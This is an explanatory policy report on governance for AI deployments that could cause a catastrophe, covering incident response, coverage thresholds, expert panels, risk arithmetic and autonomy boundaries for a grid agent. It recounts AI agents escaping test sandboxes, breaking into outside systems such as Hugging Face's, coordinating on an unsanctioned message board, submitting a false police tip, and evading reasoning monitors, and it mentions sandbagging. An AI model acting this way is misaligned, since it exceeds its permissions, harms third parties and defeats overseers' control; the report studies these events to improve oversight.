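# Governance requirements for AI deployments that could cause a catastrophe

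## What incident response does and where it falls short

Incident response is how an organisation prepares for a failure or an attack, detects it, contains it, repairs the damage and learns from it. Cybersecurity teams developed the practice, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to failures of their AI systems. It suits damage that can be repaired, but some AI failures could kill many people, disable a country's electricity or water supply, or leave the system running outside anyone's control. A catastrophic-risk deployment is a use of AI in which the system's capabilities, access and autonomy are such that its failure or misuse could cause harm on this scale. The governance requirements proposed for these deployments are based on the view that repairing damage afterwards is not enough.

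### The response cycle

Suppose an online shop's customer-service chatbot starts showing customers one another's addresses and orders. Two companies are involved. The developer trained the model that the chatbot runs on. The deployer, here the shop, put the model to use, connected it to the customer records and decided what it could look up.

The shop prepared months earlier, when managers decided who may take the chatbot offline at night, told staff to keep logs of its conversations and set up a telephone line as a fallback. The shop then learns of the leak from an automatic alarm or an angry customer. Staff read the logs to find out how many people's details leaked, and why. They contain the leak by cutting the chatbot off from the customer records, and they recover by correcting its permissions, testing it and reconnecting it. They also tell the affected customers. In a review some weeks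 later, they work out why their tests missed the fault and change the plan accordingly. The repair is incomplete even in this small case, because the shop cannot make a stranger forget an address, but it can apologise, pay compensation and carry on.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts this cycle to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them. The paper divides the cycle into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. In this version, the developer keeps monitoring a model after release, decides in advance what will trigger action and who has the authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers who would lose service.

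A chatbot that only answers questions does harm mainly through what people do with the answers. An AI agent uses software tools to take a series of actions with little step-by-step direction, so it can run programs, send messages or change records by itself. When an agent fails, the damage may start on someone else's computers before anyone reads its output.

### Why some failures may need more

Incident response cannot reverse some harms. If an AI system helps somebody release a pathogen, or cuts the power to hospitals in winter, a careful review afterwards cannot help the people who died. Harm may also be too large or too scattered for the organisation that caused it to repair. A software company can rebuild its own servers, but it does not run the grid, the hospitals or the other firms whose systems its agent has damaged, and it may not have the money to compensate everyone.

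Engineers at dams and chemical works already deal with the risk of irreversible and widespread harm. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, good practice in engineering safety prioritises designing out hazards over responding to accidents. Two further concerns are more specific to AI. A failure may make later control harder, for instance if an agent obtains administrator rights over the machines that are supposed to confine it. In the extreme case, called loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A failure may also happen faster than people can react. O'Brien and colleagues list this among the difficulties of their own proposal, since automated systems can fail rapidly, while a response plan relies on people to read an alert, find the right manager and agree on what to do.

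If these points hold, some controls have to work before harm occurs, either by preventing a system from taking certain actions or by requiring a person to approve them first. Such controls cost money and make every deployment they cover less useful, including the many in which nothing would have gone wrong. The strength of the evidence for these points therefore matters, as does how large the potential harm should be before a deployment is subject to such controls. Some laws give figures for that threshold.

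### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies learned that their models had broken into outsiders' computers during tests. None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, so they are limited evidence about catastrophes, but they show how the response cycle performed when agents caused the incident.

The largest case began when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they looked for answers to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message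 board.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI realized that its own agent was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. At that point Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relays Reuters reporting, the main attack ran from 11 to 13 July and the two companies did not speak until 20 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also dates the discovery of the link to 20 July. A security alert on 19 July had prompted the investigation that found it.

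OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its internal teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and the next day the security team opened an incident. The team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but by 8 July the agents had both the board and their internet access back. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board when they restarted the agents.

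Hugging Face's own response closely followed the standard cycle. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. They brought in outside forensic specialists, informed law enforcement and changed their alarms so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. AI helped them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when they would normally have expected to need days. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and advises other defenders to have such a model ready beforehand.

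The known harm was limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) added in a 28 July update that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Within OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, but customer data and products were unaffected.

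This record supports the four arguments unevenly. Speed mattered once the attack was under way. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents gained a first foothold on Saturday 11 July and had administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters on Sunday. But the June alert had come two weeks before that Saturday, and the first sightings more than six weeks before it, so people had time to stop the runs but misjudged what they were seeing. The record gives stronger support to the argument about harm that one organisation cannot repair. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers but could not switch off the models behind them. OpenAI could have switched them off but did not know there was a reason to. The agents' administrator access inside OpenAI is a mild version of the worry about later control, because OpenAI could still stop the evaluations and lock the main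 model away.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found its own cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. On 23 July it began reviewing records of 141,006 test runs and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest of these to April, about three months before the review. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

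In all four cases, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The harm and Claude's conduct differed between cases.

| Model | Harm | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Break-in at third parties' systems | Attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials and several hundred rows of a real company's data taken; records deleted | Identified the company as real in its reasoning and continued |
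| Claude Mythos 5 | Harmful software public for about an hour and run on 15 systems; a security company's database entered | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated, against strong evidence |
| Internal research model | One company's application compromised | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Anthropic changed its assessment of these events as it investigated. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. It withdrew that judgement in September because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and further experiments pointed to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Even the research model's decision to stop looked partly like luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. The revision matters for anyone writing requirements,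 because how a response team classifies an incident affects what it fixes. A team that files an incident under "misconfigured network" will fix the network, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in early July.

The runs in these cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person to step in if anyone had been watching. But the harmful package reached all 15 systems within the hour it was online, and the software registry's automatic defences took it down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

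The least harmful incident had one of the longer delays. In July, a Claude model filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), but it had no information. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune wrote in October 2026 that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little damage, but neither Anthropic nor the police recognised what had happened while a response could still have made a difference.

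Detection was the weakest stage throughout. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have caught its intruder, and the developers took weeks to months to notice. Such lapses are serious when a database leaks, but if a deployment could cause mass harm, a response plan that begins with detection would start too late.

### Extending incident response

One reply is that better incident response is all that is needed. O'Brien and colleagues made the fullest early version of that argument in September 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model and most people knew AI as a chatbot. They expected testing before release to miss some dangers because testers cannot try every use, a deceptive model might behave well while under observation, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. They concluded that developers need to prepare ways to pull back a model already in use, which they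 call deployment corrections.

"Deployment Corrections" describes five ways a developer can respond to an incident. It can block particular users, limit how often anyone may use the model, remove or filter some of the model's abilities, forbid certain uses such as high-stakes applications, or shut the model down, up to destroying it. Having several options makes it easier to act, because customers come to depend on a model and a company that can only choose between full service and none will hesitate. The paper also outlines much of what later proposals include: triggers fixed beforehand, named decision-makers, a standing team, contracts that warn customers of possible restrictions, notice to the authorities, and fallback systems for critical users.

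An invented case in the paper shows both the appeal and the limits of incident response. A company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, which happens to make autonomous agents practical. Journalists then discover that a political opposition is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, while others are stealing computer chip designs. The company's security team restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, informs the authorities and spends several months tracing the culprits. The response is orderly and proportionate, but it starts only after the press reports the harm.

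OpenAI's changes after July 2026 are the best evidence that the cycle can improve. The company now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during all evaluations in which they use tools. OpenAI calculates that the system it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running in July. New rules specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that staff applied in June, when they let the evaluation continue. Thirty minutes is quick for a company, but the harmful package from Anthropic's tests reached 15 systems in only about an hour. By making fully automatic shutdown for severe problems its stated goal, OpenAI effectively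 concedes that people will sometimes be too slow.

Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors over the old records, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model reasoned that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted that reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that advanced models might evade monitoring and that companies have commercial and legal reasons to hold back from drastic corrections.

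The proposal has limits that better execution would not remove. It excludes open-weight models, because a developer cannot restrict a model that other people run on their own machines. It covers models that customers are using, but the 2026 break-ins began in tests where developers had deliberately switched safeguards off. The five corrections restrict access to a model, but none requires several people to approve an individual dangerous action before it goes ahead. The closing recommendations don't include outside checks that a developer's safeguards work, or a government power to order a shutdown when the developer will not act. Deployment corrections are still necessary, because a developer without them would be badly placed in any of the cases above. But on their own they leave the decision with the company whose staff, in the summer of 2026, more than once failed to see what was happening.

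A March 2026 draft annex from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, addresses catastrophic-risk deployments and proposes five groups of controls. The controls are voluntary unless a contract requires them. The annex is a reliable guide to what its drafters want companies to do, but it is less reliable on past incidents, which are better cited from primary sources.

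## Deciding which deployments qualify

Anyone defining which deployments a catastrophic-risk requirement covers has to decide which kinds of harm count, how much harm makes a failure a catastrophe, and how to identify the systems that could cause one. Legislators, AI companies and the drafters of the Cloud Security Alliance's annex have made these decisions differently, so a deployment can qualify under one text and none of the others.

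### Kinds of harm

The annex lists four categories of risk: infrastructure disruption, mass financial manipulation, weapons, and recursive self-improvement without oversight. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human input.

Whether a deployment falls into one of these categories depends mostly on what the system can access. An agent that can send commands to grid switches or water pumps could disrupt infrastructure, while one that only reads the sensors could at worst mislead an engineer. Mass financial manipulation requires authority to place orders or move money, or a way to reach large numbers of investors. For weapons, the relevant access is to laboratory equipment, specialised design software or military systems. A system could improve itself without oversight if it can change training code, start large training runs and deploy the result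 before anyone reviews it.

The annex also relies on Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, numbered tiers that paired more capable models with stronger protections. These tiers were already out of date when the draft appeared in March 2026. Anthropic had moved to the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February, and the policy now recommends a strong written argument that a system is safe, whatever its tier. It still uses the old label in "ASL-3 protections", a set of safeguards that Anthropic promises to maintain or improve.

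Other texts categorize the risks differently. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) ties "catastrophic risk" to three kinds of conduct by a frontier model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies four systemic risks. Like Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are frontier safety frameworks, which are published company policies that link dangerous levels of ability to safeguards.

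| Text | Main categories |
|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance annex | Infrastructure disruption; mass financial manipulation; weapons; recursive self-improvement without oversight |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
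| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |

Only the annex lists financial harm as a separate category. SB 53 covers some of it, because its list of serious crimes includes extortion and theft, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. That provision would not cover a trader who directs a model step by step to rig a market, or a trading agent that crashes a market by mistake, since the agent steals nothing.

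OpenAI's criteria suggest why a company might leave out financial manipulation. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021 and either immediate or impossible to remedy. People manipulated markets long before 2021, and exchanges can sometimes cancel trades. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale or a lower cost, so a fraud against millions of people at once might qualify.

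The companies differ on whether to cover harmful manipulation. Google includes models whose persuasive abilities someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* excludes persuasion from the framework and leaves it to other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The annex covers only financial manipulation. Someone who used a model to persuade the people of a coastal region to ignore a genuine evacuation order could kill thousands, and of the three company frameworks, only Google's has an obvious place for this risk. The argument for excluding persuasion is that nobody has a good way to measure how many deaths a persuasive model would add, but that difficulty does not make the harm smaller.

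Treatment of nuclear weapons also varies. SB 53, the EU Code and Google include them, whereas OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, which means it studies them before deciding whether to track them. Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern chemical and biological agents. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which removes most military uses.

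The annex's largest gap may be loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to get the answers to a test, not to build a better model, so "recursive self-improvement" does not describe what they did. SB 53's wording about a model that evades the control of its developer or user fits better, though the harm was far too small to meet the law's definition. OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still assesses the same three tracked categories.

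### Amounts of harm

Some texts, including the *AI Kill Switch Act* (text dated 13 July 2026), use numbers to define a catastrophe. The bill, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the government order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents.

| Text | People | Money | Use of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act (bill) | At least 10 deaths | At least $100 million in economic damages | Defines one of four kinds of incident that permit a government order |
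| SB 53 (law) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Defines catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI (company policy) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Selects the capabilities that the company tracks |
| Anthropic (company policy) | No figure | No figure | Describes existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |

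The lowest and highest figures differ more than a hundredfold in deaths and more than a thousandfold in money, partly because they serve different purposes. The bill's figures apply to harm that has already happened, when it would make no sense to wait for a larger toll. OpenAI uses its figures to decide where to focus its safety work, which it notes also covers less severe harm. Even so, "catastrophic" or "severe" may not mean the same thing in two documents.

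Suppose an agent mistakenly cuts a region's power for a winter night, killing 30 people and causing $600 million in losses. The incident would meet the Kill Switch Act's thresholds for both deaths and losses. It would meet SB 53's only if at least 21 more people were seriously injured, because that law adds deaths and serious injuries together. It would fall far below OpenAI's thresholds. The kind of loss also matters. Most of the cost of a blackout is lost business, which counts as economic damage under the Kill Switch Act. SB 53 instead covers "damage to, or loss of, property", and although this includes intangible property, it is not obvious that a day's missed sales would qualify.

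SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from a single incident. An agent that stole $200 million from each of ten banks in unrelated attacks would do $2 billion of damage, but no single attack would reach the threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to qualify, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. The last gap matters because irreversibility is a main reason for having special controls.

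The Kill Switch Act's other three kinds of incident require no deaths or damage, so a government need not wait for casualties before acting. They are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. All four kinds exclude structured testing, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test.

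A company may also use two definitions of catastrophic risk at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, notes that its Preparedness Framework may define the term differently and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. A contract that forbids "catastrophic risk as defined by the developer" could therefore refer to either definition, so it is safer to write the figures into the contract.

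### Tests of coverage

Besides defining harm, rules need a way to identify the systems that could cause it, and the simplest is by size. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Kill Switch Act would cover systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology itself.

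These training thresholds may be close together now, but they will diverge. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. If the rent fell to $1, the same run would cost about $70 million, putting it below the bill's threshold but still above California's. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the government to update its definitions every year.

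Size is easy to check, hard to dispute, and known before anyone tests the model. A size threshold also exempts small companies. But size measures danger only indirectly. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

Size tests also apply mainly to whoever makes or sells the model. A water company that buys a model and connects it to its pumps is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because it has not trained a frontier model. The Kill Switch Act would not cover it either, because it does not offer the model to anyone else. The model's developer is still covered but may not know that the model is connected to the pumps.

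Testing a model's capabilities is a more direct way to judge its danger. Google defines critical capability levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way. It runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to these levels, and it sets alert thresholds below them so that the warning comes early enough. Google tries to give the model suitable tools and computing power during these tests, because the model may succeed with them at tasks it would otherwise fail. In April 2026, Google added "tracked" levels for significant but less extreme risks.

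OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model to reach Critical. But OpenAI describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so the rating doesn't establish what it can do in a particular deployment, where it may lack them.

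A model may also deliberately perform badly in a capability test, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is either to find a way to draw out the model's full ability or to assume a cautious upper limit on it. The second option is sensible, but it reintroduces the judgement that testing seemed to avoid.

The remaining approach is to examine the deployment's tools and permissions, which can change the risk even when the training cost, the developer's revenue and the capability rating stay the same. Suppose a regional water company uses a capable model to summarise maintenance reports for an engineer, on a computer with no connection to the treatment plants. The worst likely outcome is that the model overlooks a fault the engineer might have caught. If the company then gives the same model the credentials for the control systems of 40 plants and lets it adjust the chemical dosing overnight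 without approval, one bad command repeated across the plants could poison the water of several hundred thousand people.

A weak model with credentials to send dosing commands would be almost as dangerous as a strong one, because sending a wrong command takes little skill. This is the best argument for considering permissions when deciding which deployments qualify, and for placing duties on deployers. For weapons, a model's capabilities matter more than its permissions, because a chatbot with no tools could still help a person with basic technical training make a known pathogen. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers that kind of help.

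Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that prohibitions address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They conclude that when governments regulate mainly by use, enforcement comes only after harm occurs. They also point out that every system built on a model inherits the model's capabilities, which nobody can see by looking at a single application. A water company, for example, may be unable to tell whether its model could break out of the computer used for reporting.

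A test based on permissions can miss some of what a deployment could reach. The 2026 break-ins showed that listed permissions can be wrong and that a model that is good at hacking may be able to extend them. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. For a model with a Critical cyber rating, the assessor should ask what the deployment could reach if its first barrier failed.

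Some companies already combine the tests. The monitoring rule that OpenAI adopted after the break-in depends on both capability and tools. It applies to models at least as capable as the company's Sol model, and for Astra it extends beyond training and evaluations to every use with tools. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained. A workable rule for deployers could also combine tests. Size would determine which developers must test their models and give the results to their customers, and permissions would determine whether a particular use qualifies. Weapons knowledge would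 need an exception, because that capability alone should be enough for a deployment to qualify.

### The expert panel

Many cases will remain doubtful, and the annex refers these to a panel of at least seven experts. They score the deployment over three rounds, and the median scores determine whether it qualifies. The procedure resembles the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. It is meant to let experts learn from one another without the most senior person deciding the outcome.

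The median is the middle score once the scores stand in order. Suppose that seven experts finish the third round with these ratings for the likelihood of catastrophic harm:

Unlikely, Unlikely, Unlikely, **Unlikely**, Likely, Likely, Likely

Three of the seven experts think a catastrophe is likely, but the median rating is "Unlikely", so the deployment does not qualify. It would qualify if one of the other four experts also thought a catastrophe was likely.

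Using the median estimate prevents one alarmist from forcing expensive controls on a harmless system, or one friend of the company from getting a dangerous one through. But the median ignores how far apart the experts are. Suppose three of seven experts put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the other four put it at 1 in 100,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, while the average is about 1 in 230, more than 400 times higher. However, one wild guess can dominate the average. Which figure deserves more trust depends on why the experts disagree. If the three worried experts include the only person who has run a power grid, the majority may be missing something.

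"Unlikely" is also a poor cutoff. If controls cost *C* a year and would prevent a loss of *L*, they pay for themselves once the yearly probability of that loss exceeds *C*/*L*. For controls that cost $1 million, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000 if the loss is $1 billion, SB 53's property threshold, and 1 in 100,000 if the loss is $100 billion. This calculation overstates the benefit of controls by assuming that they always work, but it also leaves out the value of lives beyond the financial loss. Still, almost anyone would call a probability of 1 in 1,000 unlikely, so a panel that used the word in its ordinary sense would reject deployments for which the controls were well worth buying.

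Anyone adopting the method could fix much of this. The panel could attach a range of probabilities to each word, so that "Unlikely" does not mean 1 in 10 to one member and 1 in 10,000 to another. A deployment could qualify if two or three members still rate the harm "Likely" after the last round, unless the majority answers their reasons in writing. That rule would place more harmless systems under strict controls, but this is less serious than missing a system that causes mass harm. The panel should also keep the first-round scores, because members who agree by the third round may have been persuaded by evidence or may just be tired. A panel of eight can split evenly between "Likely" and "Unlikely", which have no middle value between them, so someone has to decide in advance which way a tie goes. Whoever appoints four of seven members can control the result, which is a reason not to let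 the team that wants to deploy make the appointments.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Assessing deployments one at a time can hide the total risk. Suppose each deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that it does not is 0.9999. If 100 such deployments are independent of one another, the chance that none causes a catastrophe is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.990. The chance of at least one is therefore:

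1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1% a year.

If 100 deployments each carry an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a catastrophe per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is about 9.5%. A company might reasonably regard a 1 in 10,000 annual risk as very safe, while a government that has to live with all 100 deployments might not.

Independence is a strong assumption here because many deployments run on the same few models and share their flaws. If all 100 deployments failed together or not at all, the chance of any failure in a given year would fall back to 1 in 10,000, but 100 failures would then happen at once. The expected number of failures is one per century in both cases, but emergency services would find simultaneous failures much harder to handle than separate ones. The Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents, shows that failures of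 AI systems can cluster.

Assessors will not soon be able to establish a figure like 1 in 10,000 from experience. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk is that low, an assessor would need to observe about 30,000 deployment-years without a catastrophe. A hundred deployments would take 300 years to accumulate that many, and companies replace their models within months.

Engineers usually estimate the risk of a rare disaster by breaking it into steps. An assessor might work out how often an agent attempts a forbidden action, how often the barrier fails, and how often the result is serious, and then multiply the three. Near misses can provide some of the data. For instance, Anthropic's first count of break-ins came to about one in 47,000 test runs. But that count missed a case, so the rate depended on how well people searched. The rate also came from cybersecurity tests, so it provides little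 evidence about the risk at a water company.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps again assumes that they are independent, which is especially doubtful with capable AI systems. A model that can defeat the sandbox may be able to defeat the monitor too. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts fail together once in 10,000 attempts if they are independent, but once in 100 if the same skill defeats both. Testing the barriers separately doesn't reveal this difference.

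The main frameworks don't use such figures. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk", without a percentage. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and warns that developers may differ widely over what makes a good assessment. These statements fairly describe the state of knowledge, but they leave the decision largely to the company that profits from the deployment.

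Numerical risk estimates are still useful for exposing disagreement and checking whether a claim can be supported. A company that reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 should be able to say which step contributes most and what evidence would change the figure. If it cannot, the number is no more informative than the word "unlikely". Consequences may be a better basis for deciding which deployments qualify. Dam regulators in the United States classify a dam by what its failure would do downstream, regardless of its condition. Under a similar rule, an AI deployment would qualify if its permissions and capabilities could lead to mass harm, and the estimated likelihood would affect only how strict the controls should be. The drawback is that people can imagine nearly any powerful agent causing a disaster, so the assessor has to describe a specific path from the system's access to the harm.

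### When to decide again

An assessment goes out of date when the system changes, and most existing rules tie reassessment to changes in the model. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It also checks for such changes after rounds of further training, and may do so for models behind the frontier. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model.

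None of these triggers would apply if the water company gave an unchanged model access to its plants' controls, so deployers need triggers of their own. They should reopen the assessment when they add a tool or credential, remove an approval step, or greatly increase the number of agents, and when the same model is involved in an incident elsewhere. Even a change to a commercial setting can matter. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a higher limit on requests made autonomous agents practical.

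A fixed review date is a useful backstop, but a yearly review can miss important changes. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. By 7 August 2026, less than 16 months later, it had determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. A deployer that reviewed its systems annually could have approved one under the first judgement and kept it running for months after the second. Developers should tell deployers when they change a model's capability rating, and the change should trigger a reassessment of every deployment that uses the model.

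## Limiting what the system is able to do

Once a deployment qualifies, the most direct control is to limit what the system can do. An autonomy boundary lists what the system may do alone, what it may do only with approval, and what it may never do. It also names the technical mechanism that enforces each entry, because without enforcement the list only describes how the company wants the system to behave.

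One example is an agent that helps balance an electricity grid. The power supplied to a grid has to match what customers are using almost exactly at every moment. When supply falls short, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 hertz, and if it drops far enough, automatic equipment disconnects whole districts to keep the rest of the grid running. In the invented region used here, customers use about 5,000 megawatts (MW), and the operator keeps 500 MW of spare capacity ready in case its largest power station fails. The agent monitors demand and the weather, and adjusts a fleet of batteries to correct small errors in the operator's schedule.

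Official advice is more cautious than this example. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, describes predictive models as usually working close to an industrial site's equipment, with some local controllers already using small ones for load balancing. It describes language models as usually staying in the business offices, sometimes using data exported from the plant. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which has co-authors in four other governments, goes further and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An operator that followed this strictly would let the agent only make recommendations. The example gives the agent slightly more authority because a boundary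 is hardest to write for a system that can act.

### The three lists

The numbers below are illustrative. Most of the risk categories come from the Cloud Security Alliance's annex, with loss of control added.

| List | Action and limit | Mechanism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Read demand, weather and battery data | Read-only account on a copy of the data | Infrastructure disruption |
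| Alone | Move the batteries' total output by up to 10 MW in five minutes, and up to 50 MW from the schedule | Gateway that checks every command | Infrastructure disruption |
| Alone | Accept standing offers of power, up to $5,000 an hour and $40,000 a day | Cap in the payment system | Financial manipulation |
| With approval | Move output 50 to 200 MW from the schedule | Gateway holds the command until staff release it | Infrastructure disruption |
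| With approval | Start or stop a power station | Control-room staff hold the only credential | Infrastructure disruption |
| Never | Disconnect customers, operate high-voltage switches or change safety settings | No credentials and no network route | Infrastructure disruption |
| Never | Trade on the wholesale market | No trading account | Financial manipulation |
| Never | Change its own instructions, weights or limits | Storage that the agent can't write to | Recursive self-improvement; loss of control |
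| Never | Create agents, rent computing power or open accounts | Fixed computing allowance; no cloud credentials | Loss of control |
| Never | Contact internet addresses other than the weather service | Network allowlist | Loss of control |

Any action that is not on one of the lists is forbidden. Otherwise the operator would have to foresee and ban every harmful action.

### Setting the limits

The battery limits are based on the worst thing the agent could do while obeying them. It could push the batteries 50 MW above schedule and then pull them 50 MW below, a swing of 100 MW, or a fifth of the operator's spare capacity. At 10 MW every five minutes, that swing would take 50 minutes, giving the control room time to notice. Limiting only the size of each command would not be enough, because sixty 10 MW commands in one minute would shift 600 MW. Spending likewise needs a daily cap, because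 $5,000 an hour adds up to $120,000 a day.

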